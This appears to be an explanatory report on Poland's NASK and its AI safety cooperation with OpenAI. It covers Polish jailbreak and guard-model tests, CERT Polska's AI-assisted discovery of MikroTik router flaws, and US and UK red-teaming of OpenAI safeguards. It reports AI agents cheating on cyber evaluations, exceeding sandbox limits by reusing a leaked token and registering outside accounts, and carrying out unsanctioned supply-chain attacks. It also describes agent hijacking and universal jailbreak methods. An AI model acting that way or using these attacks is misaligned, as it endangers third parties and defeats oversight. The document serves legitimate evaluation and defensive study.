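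PLLuM's excellent result deserves some suspicion. Its developers had trained it to resist a wide range of attacks, and Krasnodębska and colleagues credit this training for its low failure rate. If those attacks resembled the ones in the test, PLLuM may have partly memorized what to refuse, which is the problem Eval FM is about. NASK is also closely involved in PLLuM, so it would be better if an outside team repeated the test with its own attacks.

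Llama Guard is another weak point, because the researchers used it both to select the harmful prompts and to judge the answers. Any subtle harmful request that it mistook for harmless was left out of the test. It also flagged Bielik's answers as unsafe when they included a warning about harm, which may explain some of Bielik's poor score. A reviewer read 473 of the harmful prompts and found that 90% were well formed but only 43% matched the intended style, so the attacks were less varied than planned. Each attack was also a single message, whereas a real attacker can continue the conversation.

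### Guard models for Polish

The same group then tried to build a better guard. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) started with more than 7,000 prompts and answers in Polish. Llama Guard gave each a provisional label, and three annotators corrected the labels by hand. All three labelled the first 100 texts separately and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The team set aside 900 texts for testing, 50 for each of 14 hazard categories and 200 safe ones, and kept the rest for training.

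They made a second version of the test by adding 1 to 20 small errors to each text, such as typos, swapped letters and missing Polish accents. A person can still read "bom6" as "bomb", and a good guard should recognise it too.

The team scored each guard by macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for "unsafe" and "safe", with 1 being perfect. The F1 score for "unsafe" is high only if the guard finds most of the harmful texts and rarely flags a safe one. A guard that flagged all 900 texts would catch every harmful one but have a macro F1 of only 0.44, because it would never identify a safe text.

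On the clean test, Llama Guard scored 0.840 as Meta released it and 0.938 after the team trained it on all their Polish data, but the retrained version scored only 0.814 on the copy with errors. The most robust guard was HerBERT, a much smaller Polish model. Trained only on a few thousand hand-checked Polish texts, it scored 0.927 on the clean test and 0.913 on the copy with errors. When the team added a hundred thousand translated texts, its score with errors dropped to 0.879.

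The test also included four OpenAI models, which the researchers prompted to act as guards. GPT-4.1 was the best model in the test at naming the type of harm, scoring 0.783 against HerBERT's 0.663. But when it was given one example of each hazard, its score for telling safe from unsafe text fell from 0.841 on clean Polish text to 0.542 on text with errors, a weakness that a test on clean text alone would have missed. These results are little evidence about ChatGPT today, because OpenAI has released much stronger models since and classifying text is a different task from refusing a request.

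*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025), by Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, also studies typos. Their attack uses a small "proxy" model to find the words that matter most in a text, then alters those words. An attacker can do this on a laptop before sending anything to the larger model. The researchers tested the attack on Polish, found potential vulnerabilities, and showed how to extend it to other languages.

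### Why protections in English may fail in Polish

Developers train most safeguards on English examples. Some of the effect carries over to other languages, because a large model's internal representations of a Polish question and its English translation partly overlap. Where they overlap little, the model may process a Polish request well enough to answer it without linking it to the English requests it was trained to refuse.

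Polish grammar makes this harder. The word for "password", *hasło*, has nine written forms, and two of them, *haśle* and *haseł*, don't contain the stem *hasł-*. A simple word filter would need all nine, plus the versions without accents that people type on their phones. A language model handles them much better, but each form still appears less often in its training data than the English word does. Slang and dialect are harder still, and translated training data contains little of either.

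NASK's papers do not show how large the gap is in practice. Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models may be more permissive in Polish than in English, but they did not run the attacks in English, so Llama 3.1 8B's 19.7% could be typical of that model in any language.

The *PL-Guard* study compares the two languages, and its results do not fit the theory well, because neither comparison shows an English-centred guard doing clearly worse in Polish. The original Llama Guard, which does not officially support Polish, scored 0.840 on the Polish test and 0.786 on an English translation of it. On a second benchmark, originally in English, it scored 0.789 in English and 0.784 in Polish. The first comparison may favour Polish, since the annotators started from Llama Guard's own labels and nobody checked the machine translation by hand.

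HerBERT, by contrast, was trained only on Polish and did badly in English. The version that scored 0.935 in Polish scored 0.638 on the English translation. If an office relied on it alone, an attacker could make the guard less effective by switching to English.

NASK could run a better experiment fairly cheaply. It could write several hundred harmful requests in Polish, have professionals translate them, and send both versions to the same model. Human judges would have to assess the answers in both languages, because a guard model that was weaker in Polish would distort the comparison. South Korea's institute might do the same for Korean.

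### What would work on a closed model

OpenAI doesn't give customers the weights of its leading models, but some of NASK's methods need only a model's answers. *PL-Guard* tested four OpenAI models more than a year before the agreement, and a Polish ministry could run HerBERT on the answers of whatever chatbot it uses.

In principle, red-teaming a model in Polish requires only an ordinary account, but the company that runs the model may close that account. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training cybersecurity models, reports that Anthropic suspended the account used to send harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 so quickly that the test could not be finished. NASK would need OpenAI to exempt its testers from such suspensions.

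The same paper points out that a company's hosted model comes with extra safety controls around it. When a harmful request is refused, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. The distinction matters because OpenAI could sell the same model elsewhere with weaker filters. To measure each layer, NASK would need to run its prompts with the filters on and again with them off.

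NASK would also need better judges than it used in 2025. In *Feyospace-v1*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 0.4% of harmful cybersecurity requests, or 2 out of 500. At that rate, it would give about 75 harmful answers to NASK's 18,656 Polish prompts. A guard model that wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless answers would add about 186 false alarms, so people would have to read every flagged answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose to 2.4% when attacks spanned several messages, which suggests that NASK's single-message attacks would understate the risk.

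NASK can keep its private test questions off the internet, but to test a closed model it has to send them to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could later train on them, perhaps by accident. Unless OpenAI promises not to keep the questions, NASK should treat each set as used up after one run.

Much of SAFEAI and Eval FM would require deeper access. Detecting training data depends on seeing the probability the model gives each word, and companies often limit customers' access to these probabilities. OpenAI could more simply search its own training data and let NASK check a sample. Steering and the more powerful searches for backdoors require access to the model's weights or internal activity. OpenAI is very unlikely to send NASK its weights, since a leak would give away its most valuable property. NASK could develop its methods on open models, then apply them to OpenAI's models on OpenAI's computers,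 under supervision. If OpenAI's staff ran the code instead, NASK would have to trust them to report the results faithfully. Fine-tuning is easier to study, because where OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, NASK can measure the model's refusals before and after without seeing the weights.

None of these three papers tests agents, which is the largest gap in the published work. The papers cover what a model writes, but the most worrying recent incidents have involved actions taken by agents. NASK's experience with Polish could still help. Its researchers could hide instructions in Polish and English on practice web pages and test whether an agent is more likely to obey the Polish ones.

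## How CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to find router flaws

NASK and OpenAI already had a working relationship when they signed the October agreement. On 2 July 2026, NASK announced that it had access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for security specialists. By early September, CERT Polska, NASK's incident response team, had used it and a newer OpenAI model to find serious flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik.

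### Access to GPT-5.5 Cyber

OpenAI built GPT-5.5 Cyber to find security holes in software, write patches for them and analyse malicious programs, according to the NASK statement in Nauka w Polsce's *NASK* (2026). NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, told Rzeczpospolita that the institute was using it to scan the systems of Polish public offices and companies, and to test NASK's own products.

Ordinary models are frustrating for this work because they refuse so much of it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a program that checks for the flaw. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for security workers whose identity it has checked, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and runs it on a practice server,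 but won't try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also try it on a live website, since some of its users have permission to attack the systems they are testing.

Spider's Web's *Polska dostała specjalną AI. Użyje ją, by nas chronić* (2026) points out that attackers could use such a model too. OpenAI therefore vets the users of GPT-5.5 Cyber more strictly, limits what they may use it for and monitors their accounts for misuse. Users also need a login that a fake website can't steal. OpenAI says its safeguards block activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems, even for trusted users.

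The first version, which OpenAI released to selected users in May, mainly refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and was not much more capable. The full version, released on 22 June, refused fewer requests and was also more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the full version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, where agents only have to reproduce known flaws (85.6% compared with 81.8%).

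GPT-5.5 Cyber is part of Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that OpenAI announced on 11 May. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* describes Daybreak as the company's answer to Anthropic's model Mythos. The programme also includes a tool that scans code and proposes repairs, and a project that pays security researchers to help the maintainers of open-source software, such as Python. OpenAI justifies the programme by arguing that AI has made flaws easy to find, so fixing them is now the slow part. Marcin Dudek, who heads CERT Polska, said much the same to Rzeczpospolita in July.

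Rzeczpospolita also reported that the White House had approved Poland's access. The newspaper treated this as a considerable favour because Washington had recently barred foreigners, including Poles, from Anthropic's newest models. NASK's statement does not mention the White House.

NASK said Poland was the third country in Europe to get access to the model, which some coverage shortened to "the third country". NASK's claim fits OpenAI's announcement of 22 June, which lists France and Germany as partners under Trusted Access for Cyber and mentions the United Kingdom separately. The announcement also lists Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, so Poland was not third in the world. The Asia Business Daily had made that claim for South Korea a few weeks earlier in *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*.

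The programme's name also varies between sources. NASK calls it Government Trusted Access for Cyber, as does South Korea's science ministry, according to Digital Today. CERT Polska expands the initials GTAC as "Government and Trust Agency Collaboration". NASK's version is almost certainly right, because OpenAI calls the parent scheme Trusted Access for Cyber.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told reporters in South Korea that GTAC always provides the latest models, Digital Today reported. That is probably how CERT Polska came to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer general model, alongside GPT-5.5 Cyber. In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber and made physical security keys compulsory, according to CentrumXP.

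### How the research worked

MikroTik distributes RouterOS as machine code, the form that a processor runs, and does not publish the human-readable source code. Anyone looking for flaws has to work out what the program does from long lists of low-level instructions. This work is slow and tedious, and few people do it well.

CERT Polska first built an isolated laboratory so that the AI agent could not reach real routers outside it while practising break-ins. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ разобрал патч MikroTik за час и нашёл полный вход без пароля*, the laboratory had 40 virtual machines, or simulated computers, running 24 versions of RouterOS. The team also had 39 snapshots, or saved states. If a test crashed a router or changed its settings, the agent could restore a snapshot and start the next test on a clean machine.

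The researchers gave the agent documents on how RouterOS is built and rules for running tests safely. According to CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended*, the agent then created and restored machines, and downloaded and compared versions of RouterOS. It also analysed the machine code along with the published standards for internet protocols, and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws.

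A protocol, the set of rules by which two computers communicate, normally has stages. The computers connect, one proves who its user is, and only then can the user give commands. A *state machine* is a diagram of these stages, with arrows for the permitted moves between them. In one particularly effective approach, the agent modelled protocols this way and checked what RouterOS did when a stage was missing, repeated or out of order.

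Programmers tend to test the message orders they had in mind, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If a protocol has eight kinds of message, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five messages. A person might try a few dozen, but an agent can use the diagram to pick out the suspicious sequences and run hundreds of them overnight. The published standard also specifies what should happen at each stage, so the agent has a fairly clear way to tell whether a response is wrong.

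One flaw involved SSH, a protocol that administrators use to control routers remotely. SSH sets up an encrypted connection, checks the user's identity and then accepts commands. Either computer may ask to replace the encryption keys, even during the login. CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) explains that when this happened during a login, RouterOS moved on to the command stage instead of returning to the unfinished login. The programmers had presumably tested key changes and logins many times, but not a key change during a login.

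People still did much of the work. They chose which parts of RouterOS to examine and confirmed every suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system. They repeated each test on a clean machine and ran negative controls, which are tests that should fail. For example, if a script seems to get into a router without a password, the researchers can run it on a version that should be immune. If it reports success there too, the script is faulty and the flaw may not exist.

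CERT Polska says that preparing the background material, designing the laboratory, choosing directions and checking the results took the most work. In its warning, the team says the models "significantly accelerated" the analysis but does not say by how much. In July, Nielek had called the model very useful but denied that his specialists were less effective without it.

### The six flaws

Each publicly known software flaw gets a CVE number to identify it. Many also get a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. CERT Polska (2026) published the six RouterOS flaws on 5 September. In a warning that day, it gave scores for the three it considered most important.

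| Flaw | What an attacker could do | CVSS score | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-67276 | Log in over SSH as a known user without that user's private key | 9.2 | 7.9 onwards |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Read scraps of the router's memory, or make it restart | 8.8 | 6 and 7 |
| CVE-2026-67278 | Pose as a trusted server when the router connects to one | Not in the warning | 7 |
| CVE-2026-67279 | Get past the SSH login stage and create or overwrite files | Not in the warning | 6 and 7 |
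| CVE-2026-67281 | Read protected files, including ones with passwords, through the web interface | Not in the warning | 7.20 onwards |
| CVE-2026-86060 | Give an SSH session full administrator rights | 9.2 | 6 and 7 |

Attackers combined two of these flaws, CVE-2026-67279 and CVE-2026-86060, and CERT Polska named the combination MikroTrick. The first let them past the login stage but gave them no administrator rights. The second could give them those rights, but only once they were past that stage. Together, the flaws gave an attacker complete control of the router without a password or a key.

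Early reports often misidentified the pair of flaws used in MikroTrick. CyberInsider, for example, named CVE-2026-67276 as the first. The mistake was easy to make because CERT Polska described CVE-2026-67276 in detail in its warning and left CVE-2026-67279 out of its top three. But an attacker needs a username and part of that user's key to exploit CVE-2026-67276, and MikroTrick required neither. CERT Polska named the correct pair in its account of 22 September.

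The mix-up also shows a limit of severity scores, which rate each flaw separately. An administrator who fixed only the three flaws with published scores would have broken the chain, but only because CVE-2026-86060 happened to be one of them.

### From the first attacks to the full account

Some coverage gave the impression that MikroTik fixed the flaws before anyone exploited them. The dates rule this out for MikroTrick:

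- **2 September 2026, at the latest:** attackers were taking over routers.
- **3 September:** MikroTik released patched versions of RouterOS, without explaining what they fixed.
- **5 September:** CERT Polska published its warning and the list of six flaws.
- **22 September:** CERT Polska published its technical account.

The attackers therefore had at least a day's head start on every MikroTik customer. The claim may be true of some of the other flaws, since CERT Polska's warning confirmed attacks only with the MikroTrick pair of flaws. But on 10 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-67277 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

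It is hard to tell how many routers the attackers took over. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* reported that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed devices, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH open to the internet on 5 September. Shadowserver did not check whether they were vulnerable, and some owners had already installed the patch. MikroTik said that most configurations were not at risk, according to SecurityWeek's *MikroTik Patches Critical Flaws Chained to Hack Routers*. The company still sent an alert to the phones of customers who had its app, which it had never done before. The patched software also looks for known traces of an attack each time the router starts.

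CERT Polska had reported flaws privately to MikroTik and planned to publish the details when the patches came out, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. MikroTik released the patches sooner than CERT Polska expected, and held back the details to give administrators time to install them. Customers began speculating on the company's forum and posting records from hacked routers. Outsiders also began to work out what the patches fixed. An alert from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, links to a blogger's analysis with the phrase "silent patch" in its title.

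CERT Polska said it published early because, by 5 September, secrecy mostly kept information from the administrators who needed it to protect their routers. The team told them what to install and which traces to look for, but withheld the attack code and anything that would make the attack easier to automate. It published the fuller account 19 days after the patches, which is a reasonable compromise, though many routers probably still had the old software.

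MikroTik's patches of 3 September only partly fixed CVE-2026-67278, as the researcher Robert Żegleń reported. The company had to release further versions, and administrators who had already installed the patches had to update again.

### The flaw that came to light after the patches

CERT Polska identified CVE-2026-86060, the half of MikroTrick that gave attackers administrator rights, only after MikroTik had fixed it, so not all six flaws came from searching old versions of RouterOS.

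When the patches came out, the team compared the new software with the old to see whether MikroTik had fixed the flaws the team had reported. It noticed changes unrelated to its reports. RouterOS now checked usernames before passing them to its login program, which suggested that a specially written username could previously interfere with that program. The new software also checked for an administrator account called "ops", so MikroTik probably already knew something about the attacks.

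The team then read the records that administrators had posted on MikroTik's forum and on Reddit. In several, a login failed and the same session then created the "ops" account, which should be impossible without a successful login. Using this clue and the new username check, CERT Polska identified the flaw within an hour and sent MikroTik the details with a working demonstration.

The evidence is too weak to credit AI with that hour, as Antipov does in his headline. The agent probably helped to find the changed code, since comparing versions was among the tasks it automated. But CERT Polska's description of the hour mentions no model, and the most important step was connecting a small change in the software with an odd pattern in strangers' records. A model could have done that, but so could an experienced incident responder, who reads such records routinely.

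The discovery was also less useful than it sounds, because MikroTik had already written the patch and the attackers already knew about the flaw. CERT Polska added an explanation of the flaw and confirmed that the update stopped the attacks.

### Comparing patches helps attackers too

An attacker can compare versions in the same way. A patch changes a small part of a large program, and the changed part shows where the flaw was. The attacker can then use the flaw against routers that don't have the patch. In the first days, CERT Polska traced every successful attack it had seen to a single internet address, so perhaps only one group knew the method, but once the patches were out, anyone with the skill could learn it.

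Security researchers have compared patches for decades, and AI makes the work cheaper and quicker. Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* describes a system of AI agents that compares patches for Microsoft Windows. One step collects public information about a flaw, and another downloads the updates. One agent then picks out the relevant files, and another takes them apart and compares them. Akamai is a security company and uses the results for defence, but a criminal could build a similar system.

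Router owners can take much longer to install a patch than attackers need to exploit the flaw it fixes. Suppose an administrator installs updates on the first of every month. A patch released on a random day will wait about 15 days on average. If attackers need an hour to understand the patch and a day to build a reliable attack, they have about two weeks to use it. Gazeta Prawna's *CERT Polska uruchamia nowe narzędzia do ochrony przed cyberzagrożeniami* (2026) reported that criminals may now need only a few hours to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. On the day MikroTik released its patches, CERT Polska happened to launch a service that tells organisations which flaws in their technology are the most dangerous.

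OpenAI can't solve this by training its models to refuse. A request to compare two versions of RouterOS and explain the difference looks the same whether it comes from CERT Polska or from a gang, and both can run the comparison on copies they own, so a refusal would stop both. That is a good argument for deciding by who is asking, as GTAC does. It also makes the rules on logins very important, because a thief with a CERT Polska researcher's account would look like a trusted defender. The restriction can't stop criminals from using other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download and run without supervision.

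Manufacturers could also keep quiet about what they have fixed, as MikroTik did at first, but that offers little protection when attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch. It may slow down less skilled attackers, but it also leaves administrators unsure whether an update is worth interrupting the network for. Automatic updates would offer more protection, at least for homes and small offices. Large organisations often resist them because a bad update can take the whole network down.

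### Using a model and evaluating it

The MikroTik research is good evidence that NASK and OpenAI can work together. OpenAI gave CERT Polska access to a model that it withholds from nearly everyone. About two months after NASK announced the access, MikroTik was releasing fixes for flaws the team had found with OpenAI's models. CERT Polska also wrote openly about which models it had used and how much work people still had to do.

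It also reflects well on the team's skill. Some of the team's habits would carry over to testing AI. A tester who thinks a trick got around a chatbot's refusals should repeat it in a fresh conversation and check that the chatbot still refuses the plain request, because the chatbot may have complied for some other reason.

CERT Polska was testing RouterOS rather than OpenAI's model, and the flaws it found don't show how many the model missed. The work also didn't test the safeguards on the public version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI had deliberately loosened the model's refusals for users like CERT Polska. CERT Polska was a customer with privileged access, whereas OpenAI says it worked with CAISI, the American institute, to evaluate GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Cyber before their release.

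Routers are also easier to test than AI models in some ways. CERT Polska could keep 24 versions of RouterOS and return to any of them. GPT-5.5 Cyber runs on OpenAI's computers, where the company can change it at any time, and NASK can't save a copy to repeat a test next year. Router test results are also clearer, because an intruder either can get in or can't, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

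NASK could turn the laboratory into a real evaluation of how much an OpenAI model helps attackers as skilled as the researchers taking part. It could give some researchers the model and others no AI, let both groups search the same software for the same number of hours, and count the confirmed flaws. The six RouterOS flaws would suit this test poorly, because their descriptions are now public and newer models may have trained on them. Six is also too few, since if one group found four and the other two, the difference could easily be luck. NASK would need dozens of unpublished flaws, and CERT Polska is one of the few organisations in Poland that might have them.

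The working relationship has not had a hard test either. When CERT Polska uses OpenAI's model to find a flaw in a MikroTik router, OpenAI gets good publicity and MikroTik has to fix the flaw. If the AI Safety Research Center found an embarrassing weakness in ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to fix it and might not want it made public.

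## OpenAI's earlier agreements with the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea

OpenAI had agreements on AI safety with four countries before it signed with NASK. The American and British institutes test its models, sometimes before release, and have found flaws that the company then fixed. Japan signed in May 2026 and South Korea in June, and their agreements so far provide for little more than sharing knowledge. The NASK agreement most resembles the Japanese one.

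### The United States

The US AI Safety Institute announced its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 29 August 2024. The institute was part of NIST, the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandum covered early access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI.

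A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, and usually neither can enforce it in court. OpenAI could presumably stop sending models at any time, though it would be expected to explain why.

The first joint report on an OpenAI model came out less than four months later. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested a version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in three areas: biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They ran the tests before OpenAI released the model but published the report on 18 December, about two weeks after the release. The two governments presumably knew the results earlier, which is what they mainly wanted.

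In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". That July, CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to the product helped the testers learn how its parts fitted together. They later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. These could have let a skilled attacker, under certain circumstances, take remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

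The testers first thought that the two flaws were useless to an attacker, because other protections in the product blocked any attack that used them. They got past these protections by adding an *agent hijacking* attack, which relies on instructions planted in something the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. The speed of the fix suggests that OpenAI could stop the attack by changing ordinary code, without retraining a model.

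This test required people who understood software flaws and people who knew how to mislead an AI agent. NASK employs both, in CERT Polska and the AI Safety Research Center. A similar test of an OpenAI agent would therefore be a sensible first project. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the agent's own flaws, much as CERT Polska later used OpenAI's models to look for flaws in routers.

The account comes from OpenAI, which published it after fixing the problem. The company did not mention how many of CAISI's attacks failed, or whether CAISI reported anything that took longer to repair. Although OpenAI fixed the flaws in one day, customers were already using the product when CAISI found them, so early access had not been enough to catch them before release.

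In May 2026, CAISI expanded its testing through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that the partnership with OpenAI was continuing under an updated memorandum, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new terms reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which gives few details about them.

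By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of various companies' models, including some that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of the government can take part.

Very little of this work is public. Among the AI announcements that NIST listed in December 2026, all the evaluations of named models cover Chinese systems, and none covers an OpenAI model. One of these systems is Kimi K3, which CAISI and the British institute tested together for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A fairly innocent explanation is that American companies share their unreleased models in confidence, while anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it without asking.

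NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the job of assessing "adversary" systems, helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, and guarding against foreign regulation that is "burdensome and unnecessary". OpenAI wants countries to develop common standards through CAISI. Poland belongs to the EU, so it might have to work on shared tests with an agency whose duties include arguing against some European rules.

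The page also shows CAISI's newest name. At the end of September 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that the president wanted agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". In response, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI's announcement of the NASK agreement swapped "Innovation" and "Standards", so the initials of its version don't match the acronym.

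The White House is also taking more direct control. It plans to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials, who will report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This could give the test results more influence over decisions, but it could also make an awkward result harder to publish if the administration is on good terms with the company being tested.

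The agreement with OpenAI has nevertheless survived a change of president, two changes of name and a renegotiation, though its purpose has narrowed. The institute announced it in 2024 as a contribution to safe and trustworthy AI, while CAISI now concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. NASK's agreement could also outlast the current government, and the ministry that supervises NASK could change the agreement's focus just as much.

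### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had access to OpenAI's systems before the British government signed its own memorandum of understanding with the company in July 2025. It tested o1 in 2024, and in May 2025 it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by trying to break them.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, signed the memorandum for the government. It named defence and security, education and justice as areas for using OpenAI's models, but Computer Weekly mentioned no promise of early access to new models. The government was already an OpenAI customer and used GPT-4o to sort public responses to consultations.

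The safeguards that UK AISI tested are meant to stop people from getting ChatGPT's help with biological weapons. They combine refusals by the model, separate monitor models (similar to the guard models that NASK builds) and account bans. UK AISI looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get around the protections for almost any forbidden question. These are far more useful to an attacker than a method that works on only one question.

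OpenAI gave the testers a good deal that no ordinary customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, without some of the usual restrictions
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitor models
- the ability to switch off some protections, including account bans, during tests

Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning can see what it noticed and what it misunderstood, so they find weak points much faster.

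Testers can switch off one protection at a time to see how much each one blocks. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and the monitor blocks 90% of those answers, so that 1% of the requests succeed. The result would also be 1% if the model refused 99% of the requests and the monitor blocked nothing. Testers who saw only the final figure could not distinguish these two systems, but the second would fail completely once somebody found a reliable way around the model's refusals.

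The two teams met about once a week from May until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, or roughly one a week. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training its classifiers (programs that label content as harmful or harmless). Some of the flaws were mistakes in the product's configuration, which testers who examined only the model would have missed. These mistakes let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

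According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off many warnings while developing one. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing the same and banned the account.

This is some of the best evidence that a public institute can make a company's product safer. The safeguards were stronger than in May, but they may not have been strong enough, since the testers could apparently still find universal jailbreaks near the end. UK AISI had also spent three months helping to improve the safeguards, so it was partly judging its own work. However, OpenAI points out that UK AISI had so much inside help that some of the failures it found would be much harder for a real attacker to discover.

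UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's own post on its collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic, dated 13 September 2025, the day after OpenAI's account. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. Automation saves attackers a lot of skilled work, so the repairs made in summer 2025 may protect less now. Warnings and account bans would still be useful, since an automated search probably has to send many requests.

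A smaller institute would struggle to keep up this pace. UK AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. NASK could send people to California for a few weeks, but a weekly cycle that lasts all summer would occupy several specialists full time.

#### What UK AISI published in 2026

UK AISI has published findings on at least three OpenAI models in 2026. In the spring it reported that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The simulated network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On a real network, an incident response team might detect the intruder before the attack was complete.

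In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded both trends, but UK AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

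Britain can use such estimates because UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. A finding about an OpenAI model can therefore influence how a British company protects its network. In Poland, a single institute could do both jobs, because NASK could test the model and its CERT Polska team could warn the people at risk.

However, the scores can misstate an agent's ability. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the answer in a way the testers never intended can look more skilled than it is, so someone has to check what it did. The institute also found that limiting an agent's computing power changes its measured ability. A model that fails under a low limit may succeed with more computing power, which a rich attacker can pay for.

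Testing can also cause harm. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI, which had disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers, started a cyber evaluation in which the agents had live internet access. Some agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that UK AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside internet services.

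UK AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet. It noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI's and UK AISI's accounts agree on the main facts, but OpenAI correctly stressed that the conditions were unlike those in its public products, while UK AISI called the incident a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape". UK AISI has since changed its security arrangements. NASK would need similar protections before it accepted models with lowered safeguards, and the isolated laboratory that CERT Polska built for its router research would be a good start.

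On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software or a service that the target relies on. This was probably the finding OpenAI liked least, and the institute published it even though it depends on the company's goodwill for access. That is good evidence of the institute's independence, and better than any statement by OpenAI about how well the two work together.

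#### Two threats to the British arrangement

UK AISI also depends on the goodwill of the US government. In October 2026 several news outlets reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with UK AISI until US authorities had assessed them. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then said that his government had worked with the US government to keep its early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. If the US government can delay UK AISI's access to models, it can also delay NASK's, and a better contract between NASK and OpenAI would not prevent that.

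In the same speech, Narayan urged AI companies not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control. As a minister, he was still asking them to do this even though his own institute had tested some of the models, which suggests that such testing carries little power by itself.

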